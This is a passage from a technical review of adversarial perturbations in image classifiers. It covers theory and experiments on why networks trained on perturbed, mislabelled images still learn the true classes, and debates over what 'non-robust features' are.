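u = (1/√m) · ( Σ₋ λᵢxᵢ − γ Σ₊ λᵢxᵢ )

The signs + and − under the sums stand for the two classes. The score is now a positive multiple of φ(v · x) − φ(u · x). Since the leaky ReLU always increases, this difference is positive exactly when v · x is larger than u · x. Subtracting u from v leaves a multiple of

q = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ

so the network answers with the sign of q · x. Although the score itself is not linear, its boundary is, and q is the same kind of label-signed sum of training examples that a linear classifier learns.

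Frei and colleagues also prove that when the inputs have equal length, every λᵢ lies between 1/(2R²) and 3/(2γ²R²). Every training example therefore contributes to q, and with γ = 0.5 no coefficient is more than 12 times another. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, all the coefficients are equal, and q points in the direction of the sum of the class +1 inputs minus the sum of the class −1 inputs. The solution is unique, so two networks of this kind trained on the same data reach the same boundary even if they start from different random weights.

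The argument fails for the ordinary ReLU, where γ = 0. Both φ(v · x) and φ(u · x) can then be zero, and the condition would require exact orthogonality. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) study nearly orthogonal data with ordinary gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size. The stable rank of the weights converges to 1 for the leaky ReLU but only stays below a constant for the ReLU. Stable rank is roughly the number of directions that the weight vectors effectively use.

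Near-orthogonality is a severe restriction. For Gaussian inputs, the number of dimensions d must be at least of order N², up to logarithmic factors, so 10,000 examples would need something like 100 million dimensions. CIFAR-10 can't meet the condition, because it requires the training inputs to be linearly independent, which is impossible for 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions. Frei and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10 and found that its stable rank never fell below 74 with the usual starting weights. With smaller starting weights, it dropped to 3.25, then rose above 10 when the network began to overfit.

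### The second network's boundary

An attack on a linear boundary moves every input along q. If tₙ is the target label of input n, the perturbation with an L2 budget ε is

δₙ = ε · tₙ · q / ‖q‖

All the perturbations are therefore the same vector, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the target. Each one is a scaled copy of the sum of training examples that defines the first network's boundary. (Kumano and colleagues attack the boundary because this keeps the algebra short. In an appendix, they derive similar results for attacks on the network's own gradient.)

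A second network now trains on the inputs xₙ + δₙ with labels tₙ. If these inputs are still nearly orthogonal, the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies again, with new coefficients μₙ. For a test input z, the second network answers with the sign of

Σₙ μₙtₙ (xₙ + δₙ) · z = Σₙ μₙtₙ xₙ · z + ε (Σₙ μₙ) q · z / ‖q‖

The target label has disappeared from the last term. It appears once in the perturbation and once as the training label, and tₙ² = 1. Dividing by Σμₙ gives two terms:

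T₁(z) = Σₙ μₙtₙ xₙ · z / Σₙ μₙ

T₂(z) = ε · q · z / ‖q‖

T₁ comes from the mislabelled images and T₂ from the perturbations. T₂ always has the same sign as the first network's output, so the two networks agree wherever T₂ is larger than T₁ in absolute value.

### Why random targets let the perturbations win

The sizes of the two terms are easiest to see when the training inputs are exactly orthogonal, all have length √d, and have equal coefficients. Consider the test input

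z = (1/√N) · Σₙ yₙxₙ

which also has length √d. It resembles no single training example, since its cosine with each is only 1/√N in absolute value. But these faint resemblances all point to the correct side. Its product with xₙ is yₙd/√N, which is positive for every example of class +1 and negative for every example of class −1.

This z is parallel to q, so q · z / ‖q‖ is simply the length of z, and T₂ = ε√d. With a budget of ε = √(d/N), that is d/√N. The other term is

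T₁ = (d/√N) × (the average of tₙyₙ)

With random targets, each tₙyₙ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of N such values is typically about 1/√N away from zero, so T₁ is about d/N.

The perturbations add up across the training set, while the mislabelled images mostly cancel. For N = 10,000, the perturbation term T₂ is d/100 and the image term T₁ is typically d/10,000, so the perturbations have 100 times as much influence as the images. With d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, T₂ is about 31 and T₁ is about 0.3.

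Kumano and colleagues prove the same rates without assuming exact orthogonality or equal coefficients, for test inputs weakly correlated with all the training examples. They show in Theorem 4.2 that as N and d grow, the two networks agree on such an input with probability at least 99.99%.

The theorem also assumes that the products in q · z do not largely cancel. If z's inner products with the training examples were just as small but had random signs, q · z would also be a sum of randomly signed terms, T₂ would fall to order d/N, and the perturbations would lose their advantage. We should therefore expect the two networks to agree on inputs that the first network classifies by a clear margin.

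### Test inputs and budgets outside the theorem

The result can fail for test inputs that closely resemble a few training examples and have little in common with the rest. The extreme case is a training input itself. For z = x₁ in the orthogonal example, every other training image drops out, which leaves

T₁ = t₁ · d/N and T₂ = y₁ · ε√(d/N)

When ε is of order √(d/N), both terms now shrink like d/N, and more training data doesn't help. If ε is below √(d/N), T₁ is larger and the second network gives x₁ its wrong target label, as expected, since it trained on a nearly identical image with that label. Kumano and colleagues argue that such failures should be rare because test sets seldom contain close copies of training images.

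The limit on the budget ε matters more. All the perturbations lie along one line, so adding them makes the training inputs less orthogonal, and the theorem stops applying to the second network when ε exceeds the order of √(d/N). Kumano and colleagues describe the budgets used in practice as order √d, which is √N times larger, or 100 times for N = 10,000.

The constants tighten the limit further. In the exactly orthogonal example, two perturbed inputs can have an inner product as large as 2ε√(d/N) + ε², so Frei and colleagues' condition keeps ε below about 0.15√(d/N), even for γ close to 1. At N = 10,000, this reduces the advantage of the perturbations from 100 to 1 to about 15 to 1. For CIFAR-10's dimension and sample size, the condition would keep ε below 0.04, whereas the experiments used 0.5.

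Each training input in this example lies √(d/N) from the first network's boundary. The theorem permits perturbations of at most 15% of that distance, so in this example it covers only attacks that fail to change the first network's classification of the training inputs. The second network still learns the clean boundary from them, because learning depends on the direction in which the inputs moved, not on whether they crossed the first network's boundary. Larger perturbation budgets would increase T₂ further if the formula still held, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

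### Flipped labels

The cancellation of the mislabelled images depends on random targets. With flipped labels, tₙ = −yₙ for every example, so the average of tₙyₙ is exactly −1. In the orthogonal example, the two terms become

T₁ = −d/√N and T₂ = ε√d

The second network learns the true classes only if ε is larger than √(d/N), the distance from the training inputs to the boundary. The two-dimensional example had the same kind of threshold. The theorem requires ε to be well below that distance, so the second network in this example learns the flipped rule.

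For non-random targets, Kumano and colleagues show in general only that T₁ and T₂ grow at the same rate, again assuming that neither sum largely cancels. They take this as a sign that learning is feasible on large datasets, because the mislabelled images don't come to dominate. But equal growth rates don't determine which term is larger.

In an appendix, Kumano and colleagues try to explain why training on flipped labels succeeds, using further assumptions. They assume that each image is the sum of a robust and a non-robust part, that the parts of different images are nearly orthogonal, and that an ordinary classifier's boundary depends only on the non-robust parts. They cite experiments to support the last assumption but do not prove it. They then estimate that the perturbations' contribution grows like √N while the mislabelled images' contribution stays constant.

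The second estimate doesn't seem to follow. The images keep their own non-robust parts, now paired with flipped labels, and these parts should also sum to order √N, with the opposite sign. The theory therefore explains the experiments with random targets much better than those with fixed targets, which are the stronger evidence that perturbations contain useful features.

### Perturbations added to noise

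If the images only interfere with learning from the perturbations, replacing them with noise should help. Kumano and colleagues analyse images of uniform random noise, each perturbed towards a random target label using the first network's decision boundary. Using noise also prevents accidental clues, such as a horse in the background of a frog photograph labelled "horse".

The noise contributes at most order √d/M to the second network's boundary, and the perturbations contribute at least order d/√(MN), up to logarithmic factors. The perturbations therefore outweigh the noise by a factor of at least order √(dM/N). The proof requires d to exceed M², so with M = N = 10,000 the inputs would need more than 100 million dimensions, and the factor would be about 10,000. When d and M are large enough and M is at least N, the two networks agree with high probability on any input that isn't too close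 to the first network's boundary. This includes the original training inputs, so the second network can classify all of them correctly without having trained on any natural image.

Kumano and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. The "natural" inputs were 1,000 vectors of uniform noise in 10,000 dimensions with random labels, so a network could only memorise them. They trained a network with one hidden layer on these vectors, used it to perturb fresh noise with an L2 budget of 0.78, and trained a second network on the result. The second network's accuracy on the original 1,000 inputs was 54% when it was trained on 10 perturbed vectors, 65% with 100 and 99% with 10,000. Training on unperturbed noise gave an accuracy of about 50%.

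The 99% accuracy is well outside the proven range, since 10,000 dimensions are far fewer than 10,000². Accuracy fell to 80% when the first network had 10,000 training inputs instead of 1,000, as expected from a term that shrinks as √N grows.

### Experiments on images

Kumano and colleagues also tested perturbation learning on real images, using a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. Their random targets always differed from the original class. Besides the usual L2 and L∞ attacks, they used a sparse attack that could change up to 10 pixels on MNIST, 35 on Fashion-MNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10, each by any amount.

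| Training set | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, random targets | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| L2, fixed targets | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| L∞, random targets | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| L∞, fixed targets | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Sparse, random targets | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Sparse, fixed targets | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |
| L2 on noise | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |
| L∞ on noise | 31.9% | 26.2% | 9.74% |
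| Sparse on noise | 33.2% | 26.2% | 9.87% |

The CIFAR-10 experiments used an L2 budget of 0.5, as Ilyas and colleagues did. Accuracy was higher than theirs with random targets (77.1% compared with 63.3%) and almost the same with fixed targets (42.8% compared with 43.7%). The architectures differed, so the gain with random targets could have several causes.

The sparse attack is a good test of the idea that a perturbation is a sum of training examples, since a few altered pixels don't look like a picture of anything. In the theory, it keeps the largest entries of q and sets the rest to zero. At a given budget, T₂ is then proportional to the square root of the share of pixels kept. If 15% of the pixels change, or about 150 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, T₂ keeps roughly 40% of its size and can still exceed T₁. The 54.9% fits this prediction. On Fashion-MNIST, though, the sparse attack with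 random targets gave only 10.5%. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels can't override a garment that fills much of the picture.

The results with noise fit the theory less well. In the theory, noise is the easier case, because the agreement extends to almost every input and the proof needs fewer assumptions. Yet when noise replaced the natural images under L2 and L∞ attacks, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 30% on MNIST and to chance on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the gap between noise and natural images, and to the network's inability to extract features from noise that generalise to natural images. A network with a linear boundary does not have this difficulty, because it responds to the direction q in the same way whatever input it is added to. A deep network's response to a perturbation can depend on the underlying image, which the theory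 does not account for.

### Very wide networks

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) avoids the orthogonality condition, mainly by assuming instead that the network has very many hidden units. Kumano and colleagues again consider a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, but the hidden units may now be ordinary ReLUs and have biases.

In a very wide network, each hidden unit has a small effect on the output, so the network can fit its training data while each unit changes very little. This is called lazy training. Almost no unit switches between active and inactive during training, so the slope of almost every unit at a given input stays at its random starting value, and the effect of training reduces to a sum over examples.

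The main results use the simplest loss, −y · f(x), which raises the correct score at a constant rate however well the network already does. After training for a time T on clean data, the input gradient at x is approximately

∇f(x) ≈ (T/N) · Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ + a remainder

The factor Φ(x, xₖ) is the average product of a random unit's slopes at the two inputs. For ordinary ReLUs, it is the share of units that are active on both inputs. With biases and inputs of length √d, it equals 1/2 if x and xₖ are identical, 1/3 if they are at right angles and 1/4 if they are opposite.

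The perturbation is again a label-signed sum of training examples, plus a remainder that comes mainly from the random starting weights. The sum varies from image to image, with examples similar to the attacked image receiving up to twice the weight of opposite ones. The remainder's length stays bounded, up to logarithmic factors, while the sum can grow like T√d, so longer training and more dimensions bring the perturbation closer to the sum.

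To compare the two networks on a test input z, the theorem uses an approximate score for each:

A(z) = (1/N) · Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) xₙ · z

B(z) = (1/N²) · Σₙ Φ(xₙ + δₙ, z) · Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ · z

A stands for the network trained on clean data and B for the one trained on perturbed images with random targets. The networks agree on z with high probability if three conditions hold, where T_f and T_g are the training times of the first and second network and the thresholds leave out constants and logarithms:

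- |A(z)| > 1 + 1/T_f
- |B(z)| > 1/T_f + (√d/ε) · ( 1/T_g + (1/N) · √(Σₙ (xₙ · z + 1)²) )
- A(z) and B(z) have the same sign

The first two conditions exclude inputs near either boundary. The last term of the second condition is the effect of the mislabelled images. With a budget of order √d, this term is at most of order d/√N, while B(z) can be of order d. The perturbations therefore have the same √N advantage as in the orthogonal case, but with a realistic budget. If the second network trains on the perturbations alone, the last term shrinks to 1/√N.

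The third condition would always hold if Φ were constant, because A and B would both be multiples of Σₖ yₖ xₖ · z. When Φ varies, the signs of A and B can differ if yₖ xₖ · z is positive for about half of the training examples and negative for the other half. The theorem applies to any data distribution, but the number of test inputs that satisfy its conditions depends on the distribution and may be small for badly behaved data.

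Kumano and colleagues set the assumptions of the two papers side by side in a one-page summary. The main differences are these:

| | Nearly orthogonal inputs | Very wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Budget | At most of order √(d/N) | Any, though a small one makes the second condition harder to meet |
| Attack | On the linear boundary | One gradient step on the network's loss |
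| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Loss | Exponential or logistic | Any differentiable, non-decreasing loss |
| Hidden units | Leaky ReLU, no biases | ReLU or leaky ReLU, biases allowed |
| Width | Any | At least of order d²(T_f + T_g)² for the simplest loss |

The required width is very large. Even for MNIST, d² is about 600,000 before multiplying by the squared training time. In Kumano and colleagues' experiments, however, about 100 hidden units were enough. They used synthetic Gaussian classes and pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and reported the best result over several learning rates. On the synthetic classes, the network trained on perturbations alone matched the clean labels more closely as the number of dimensions rose.

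The wide-network theorem removes the least realistic assumptions about the data and the attack, but it still covers only two-layer networks and two classes. It also assumes lazy training, in which the hidden units barely change, so the network doesn't develop new internal features. Under that assumption, the only class information in a perturbation is a blend of raw training images. As Kumano and colleagues acknowledge, deep networks typically learn higher-level features of images, and attacks presumably exploit those too.

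## What features the perturbations contain

Researchers disagree about which patterns adversarial attacks on deep networks change in an image, and about whether all of these patterns should be called features.

### What counts as a feature

Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the input as a feature. Nakkiran objects that this makes their definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every data distribution then has such features. He adds that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on the data.

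His dataset of black and white squares, in which noise moves each pixel value by up to 0.1, makes it easy to construct such a pair of functions. Let f be +1 on white squares and −1 on black ones. Let f′ equal f if every pixel value lies within 0.1 of its square's colour, and −f otherwise. The two functions agree on every image in the dataset. But about 300 of the 3,072 pixel values in each image lie within 0.01 of the edge of the noise range, so an attacker can flip the sign of f′ by moving any one of them outward by 0.01. By the definition, f′ is therefore useful and non-robust, although black and white squares don't differ in any fragile way.

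A similar construction works when the data leave no gaps. In the running example, a new feature can equal the sign of x₁ except within thin stripes, where the sign is reversed. If the stripes cover 0.1% of the inputs and the distance between them is less than the budget, the new feature matches the sign of x₁ on 99.9% of inputs, but an attacker can reverse it on all of them.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce either function. The relabelling experiments avoid this objection because they detect only features that one network learned from photographs and another could learn from perturbations. Nakkiran also objects that the definition depends heavily on which classifiers one considers, and the experiments don't resolve that problem. In practice, a "non-robust feature" is defined relative to both a dataset and a family of networks.

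Goh found a different flaw by averaging the weights of a robust, useful linear feature and a non-robust, useless one. The resulting feature counts as useful and non-robust, although its usefulness comes from the first feature and its non-robustness from the second.

For example, suppose an input consists of x₁ from the running example and a second coordinate z, which is noise unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The feature x₁ + 10z has a correlation of 0.58 with the label. Under an L2 budget of 0.25, its worst-case correlation is −0.87. An attack on this feature mostly changes z and barely changes x₁.

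Engstrom and colleagues reply that the fixed-target experiment excludes this case, because a new model would connect the useful part with the wrong label. This holds in the example, where a linear model trained on the perturbed inputs with flipped labels and a budget of 0.25 classifies 36% of clean inputs correctly. Its accuracy stays below 50% for any budget under 10. The CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, did much better than guessing. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two cases, and says that finding a definition that does so is an open problem.

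### Fine detail in photographs

For his other construction, Goh summed many weak principal directions of the frog and truck photographs. He left out the more robust directions and gave each of the others the sign of its correlation with the label. This construction is closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The sum is more useful than any single direction because principal directions are uncorrelated. If each of k directions has variance 1 and a correlation of r with the label, their sum has variance k and a correlation of √k · r. A hundred directions with correlations of only 0.05 combine into a feature with a correlation of 0.5. An L2 attack of size ε, however, can reduce the correlation by the same amount whether it targets one direction or the sum. That amount is ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each direction before scaling. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the reduction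 is 2.5, more than enough to reverse the feature.

In Goh's photographs, the fragile directions contain fine detail, which image researchers call high-frequency content. There is independent evidence that such detail helps identify objects. In 2019, researchers trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs from which an extreme high-pass filter had removed all but the finest detail. The filtered images look plain grey to people unless the contrast is increased, but the networks still chose the correct class out of 1,000 about half the time.

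Photographs contain a great deal of class information that people overlook. But these networks could learn only from this information, so their accuracy doesn't show how much a network trained on whole photographs uses it, or whether attacks alter it.

### Features of very wide networks

For linear models, principal directions are a natural set of features. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, extend the idea to neural networks that are wide enough for lazy training, in which the weights barely change. They use the neural tangent kernel,

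Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

where w stands for the weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network trained with squared loss, it stays constant throughout training, and the output after time t is a sum of separate parts:

f_t(x) = Σᵢ (1 − e^(−ηλᵢt)) · fᵢ(x), with fᵢ(x) = (vᵢ · Y / λᵢ) · Σₙ Θ(x, xₙ) vᵢₙ

Here λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel computed on the training inputs xₙ, Y is the list of training labels, and η is the learning rate. Each fᵢ is a function of the input and therefore a feature. The bracketed term grows from 0 to 1 during training, faster for larger eigenvalues.

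For a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, so the kernel is x · x′ and the features are the principal directions. The running example has two of them:

| Feature direction | Variance along it | Correlation with the label | Worst-case correlation, L2 budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.10) | 2.02 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| (−0.10, 1) | 0.03 | 0.57 | −0.88 |

During training, a model learns the robust feature 68 times as fast as the non-robust one. The non-robust feature points in almost the same direction, (−1, 10.1), as the model produced by perturbation learning with random targets. In this example, the new model therefore learns almost only the non-robust kernel feature.

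Tsilivis and Kempe found a similar pattern on images. They counted a feature as useful if it predicted the class better than guessing, and as non-robust if an attack could reduce its accuracy to about zero. In a task with cars and planes from CIFAR-10, the robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so wide networks learn them first. The leading features were much the same for seven kinds of kernel. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), which summarises the work, describes the useful, non-robust features as looking like random patterns to the human eye.

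They also computed perturbations from the kernel alone, using the training data and the architecture but no trained weights. These perturbations fooled wide networks trained afterwards. This is good evidence that, at least for such networks, the content of a perturbation doesn't depend on chance details of one training run. But this method worked only because lazy training keeps the kernel almost constant. In normally trained networks, the kernel can change substantially, and the features change with it.

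### Small parts of recognisable objects

A pattern may look random only because the attack places it out of context. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable objects, such as the texture of a dog's nose. An attack can change such a part without changing the dog's shape. Alternatively, non-robust features may respond to artefacts of the dataset, which predict the class but are unrelated to the visible animal.

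They tested this by training networks on perturbed images with target labels, then testing them on images built to contain only robust features. They made the test images by copying the internal representation of an adversarially trained network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with training images. If non-robust features were all separate artefacts, the networks should do no better than guessing on these images. ImageNet-9 is a nine-class version of ImageNet. ε is the L2 budget used to train the network whose representation they copied.

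| Training set | Ordinary test images | Copied, ε = 1/16 | Copied, ε = 1/4 | Copied, ε = 1/2 | Copied, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed targets | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

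The networks trained with random targets were at least about twice as accurate as guessing, but robust features can leak into their training sets. With fixed targets, any robust features the network learned should have lowered its accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still above the 10% expected from guessing, though by at most 4.3 points. The evidence from ImageNet-9 is stronger, because accuracy was above 20% in every column, compared with 11% for guessing among nine equally common classes.

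The test images may not be as free of non-robust features as the argument requires. Crawford and colleagues later found that images copied from a robust network still contain useful non-robust features that ordinary training can pick out. These may be the fragile parts of robust features that Springer and colleagues describe. Alternatively, some unrelated artefacts may have survived the copying, particularly at ε = 1/16, because a network that resists such small perturbations could still depend on patterns that a larger perturbation would destroy.

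Springer and colleagues also tested how widely networks share features. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the images copied from another ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 79.9% on images copied from the network trained at ε = 1/16 and 56.3% on those from the network trained at ε = 1. Similarly, targeted perturbations with an L2 budget of 2 were largely ineffective against other architectures when computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, but worked much better when the source model had been trained at ε of about 1/16. A little robustness seems to remove patterns that only one network uses and leave those that many share.

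### Sorting the units inside a network

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, sort the units of a network's last convolutional layer into two groups. For each image, they add random noise to every unit and adjust the amounts. One term of their objective keeps the prediction of the correct label accurate, and another, called an information bottleneck, keeps the noise close to the unit's natural variation. They call a unit robust if it can tolerate more noise than a set threshold, and non-robust otherwise. They then pass only one group's values to the rest of the network.

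They applied this mainly to adversarially trained networks. The table gives their results for VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on CIFAR-10.

| Images | All units | Robust units only | Non-robust units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| Perturbed by PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| Perturbed by the Carlini–Wagner attack | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |

The accuracies in the middle column are inflated because Kim and colleagues used the correct label to choose the units for each image. The selected units can't contain more information about the class than all the units together, so the 20-point gain over using all the units on clean images comes from the label. The 99% figures therefore provide little evidence of how well robust features classify images.

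The fall in the last column, from 34.82% to 13.66%, is more informative because Kim and colleagues chose the units on the clean image and then applied the same choice to the attacked one. Attacks do change what the noise-sensitive units respond to. When the researchers drew images of these units' activity on attacked photographs, the results looked to them like the wrong class that the network had predicted. This is a visual judgement, but it fits Springer and colleagues' view that non-robust features can correspond to something recognisable.

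### Features that share neurons

The accounts so far explain perturbations by a fragile pattern that belongs to the target class. A perturbation might also make a model predict the target class through patterns that have little to do with that class. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks often describe a layer's activity as a sum of features, each with its own direction. A layer with 20 neurons can fit only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 20 features if few of them are active at once. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that activating one feature slightly activates others whose directions overlap with it.

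On ordinary inputs, the interference between features is small and partly cancels, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose that a feature's direction has an inner product of 0.1 with those of 100 other features, and that the attacker can change feature activations by a total L2 length of ε. If the attacker spreads this change evenly over the 100 features, each rises by ε/10, and the feature under attack rises by 100 × 0.1 × ε/10 = ε, as much as if the attacker had used the entire change on it directly. With 400 overlapping features, the effect would be twice as large. The resulting perturbation would mix unrelated patterns and would probably look like noise.

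Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. They controlled superposition by changing how often the features were active. As the features became rarer, the network packed more of them into each dimension, and a perturbation of 10% of the input's length damaged the reconstruction more. Vulnerability dipped, however, when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

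The effect also worked in reverse, as training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. In the comparison Gorton and Lewis illustrate, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

Real networks are harder to study because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks of varying robustness. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, 126 autoencoder features were active on clean images, 128 on images perturbed by the one-step FGSM attack, and 351 on images perturbed by PGD.

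These measurements are consistent with interference, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether the network's robustness changed. They say they can't quantify from their results how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also investigates the link, using toy models and public datasets.

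Gorton and Lewis propose that a new network can learn about clean data from perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful patterns. But if each network packed its features together differently, the combination that imitates "horse" in one network would represent something else in another, and the new network would learn little about horses. The account therefore requires either that separately trained networks pack their features similarly or that the perturbation contains some genuine horse patterns. Possibly neither condition holds for Nakkiran's perturbations, which worked on one network but from which other networks learned nothing.

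*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects interference with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of small network but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called those 70 non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested.

The design nearly guarantees this result. When one feature in ten is active, a typical input has a length of about 10, so the attack budget, set at 10% of that length, is about 1. The faint features never exceed 0.2. To protect them, the network would have to resist perturbations five times their size, and representing them reduced the loss only slightly because the loss depends on squared errors. The experiment illustrates how adversarial training can reduce superposition, but it can't show that the non-robust features of photographs behave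 the same way.

### Changing the training objective

In all the retraining experiments described so far, the new network was trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that predicting labels is too narrow a test of a feature's usefulness. Even a meaningless mark can predict a class if someone stamps it on every training image of that class, as in a backdoor attack. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training.

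Besides supervised training, they chose three methods that learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning gives two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations, and different photographs different ones.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and predicts them from the rest.
- Diffusion training adds noise to a photograph and predicts the noise.

The researchers made a robust and a non-robust training set by copying the representations of supervised networks. They trained an encoder (the part of a network that produces the representation) on each set with each method. They fixed the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output, using the labels of the same set. They tested the classifier on ordinary photographs. To allow for differences between the methods, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on ordinary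 photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the non-robust set kept 0.433 of the natural accuracy under contrastive learning, and 0.307 under the worst of the four methods. The robust set kept 0.791 in both cases. The gap was much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes:

| Features in the training set | Supervised | Contrastive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.861 |
| Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.141 |

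(The paper gives 0.134 as the lowest ratio for the non-robust set on Tiny-ImageNet, which is inconsistent with the 0.074 in the same table.)

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, not real features. They also find that whether perturbations fool other networks depends more on the training method than on the architecture. Perturbations computed on a supervised network fooled supervised networks with other architectures but seldom fooled networks trained by the other methods.

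### Unreal features or different objectives

The comparison between the robust and non-robust sets is less even than it appears from the ratios. Li and colleagues put no limit on the total change when they made the robust images, so the new class became visible. They limited the change in each non-robust image to an L2 length of 0.5. A non-robust image is therefore almost the same as its starting photograph, which shows an object unrelated to the label.

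Supervised training on such images favors using the faint pattern, because nothing else predicts the label. The other encoders are trained without labels to represent or restore the image, which is mostly the visible object, so their training does little to preserve a pattern of length 0.5. If an encoder discards the pattern, the linear classifier can't recover it.

The running example shows how an objective can discard a highly useful feature. Suppose that an encoder must summarise each input in a single number from which a decoder reconstructs the input as accurately as possible. The best linear summary follows the direction of greatest variance, (1, 0.10). A classifier that receives only this number is correct on 84.6% of clean inputs, compared with 97.7% for one that receives only x₂. The encoder discards most of x₂, although it is a real property of the two classes, because it contributes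 little to the squared length of an input, which is all that reconstruction rewards.

Unlike a backdoor mark, which predicts the label only in images that someone has tampered with, the patterns in perturbation learning raise accuracy on untouched test photographs. They must therefore correspond to something in those photographs.

Li and colleagues' reverse experiment helps to choose between the two interpretations. Starting from random noise, they made non-robust CIFAR-10 sets using encoders trained by each of the three label-free methods. They then trained new encoders on each set by all four methods. The table gives the new encoders' accuracy on clean photographs, where guessing gives 10%.

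| Method that supplied the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked images | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

In every row, the features worked best under the method that produced them, although the masked-image features worked almost as well under contrastive learning. This pattern favours the interpretation that a feature's usefulness depends on the training objective. The other methods also produced non-robust features of their own, which they should not have done if such features were merely accidents of supervised classification.

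The boundaries between methods also depend partly on how the attack works. An attack on the full contrastive objective reduced a contrastively trained classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed the perturbed image's representation away from that of the original, reduced it to 33.20%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between methods isn't absolute.

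Their result limits the original claim. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the patterns predict labels in ordinary photographs. They didn't show that the patterns would help with other tasks, and in these experiments the patterns mostly didn't. Anyone who wants image features that work for many tasks has good reason to prefer robust ones.

Li and colleagues also question the name "robust features". They tested networks with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 3.52% after ordinary supervised training on a set copied from a robust network, 0.23% after contrastive training and 2.73% after masked-image training. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a supervised network trained on a set from an L2-robust source kept 18.93% accuracy, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Much of this robustness came from random flips, crops and colour changes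 during training. Accuracy under an L2 attack was 8.24% without them and 20.76% with all three. A dataset can therefore encourage robustness, but how much a network acquires depends on how it is trained.

### Effects on clean images

Even for classification, how useful a non-robust feature is depends on the images a network will be given. In the study of medical images described earlier, Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks, which can use every kind of feature, with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on the ordinary test images and the corrupted versions. OctMNIST contains scans of the retina.

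| Dataset and training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

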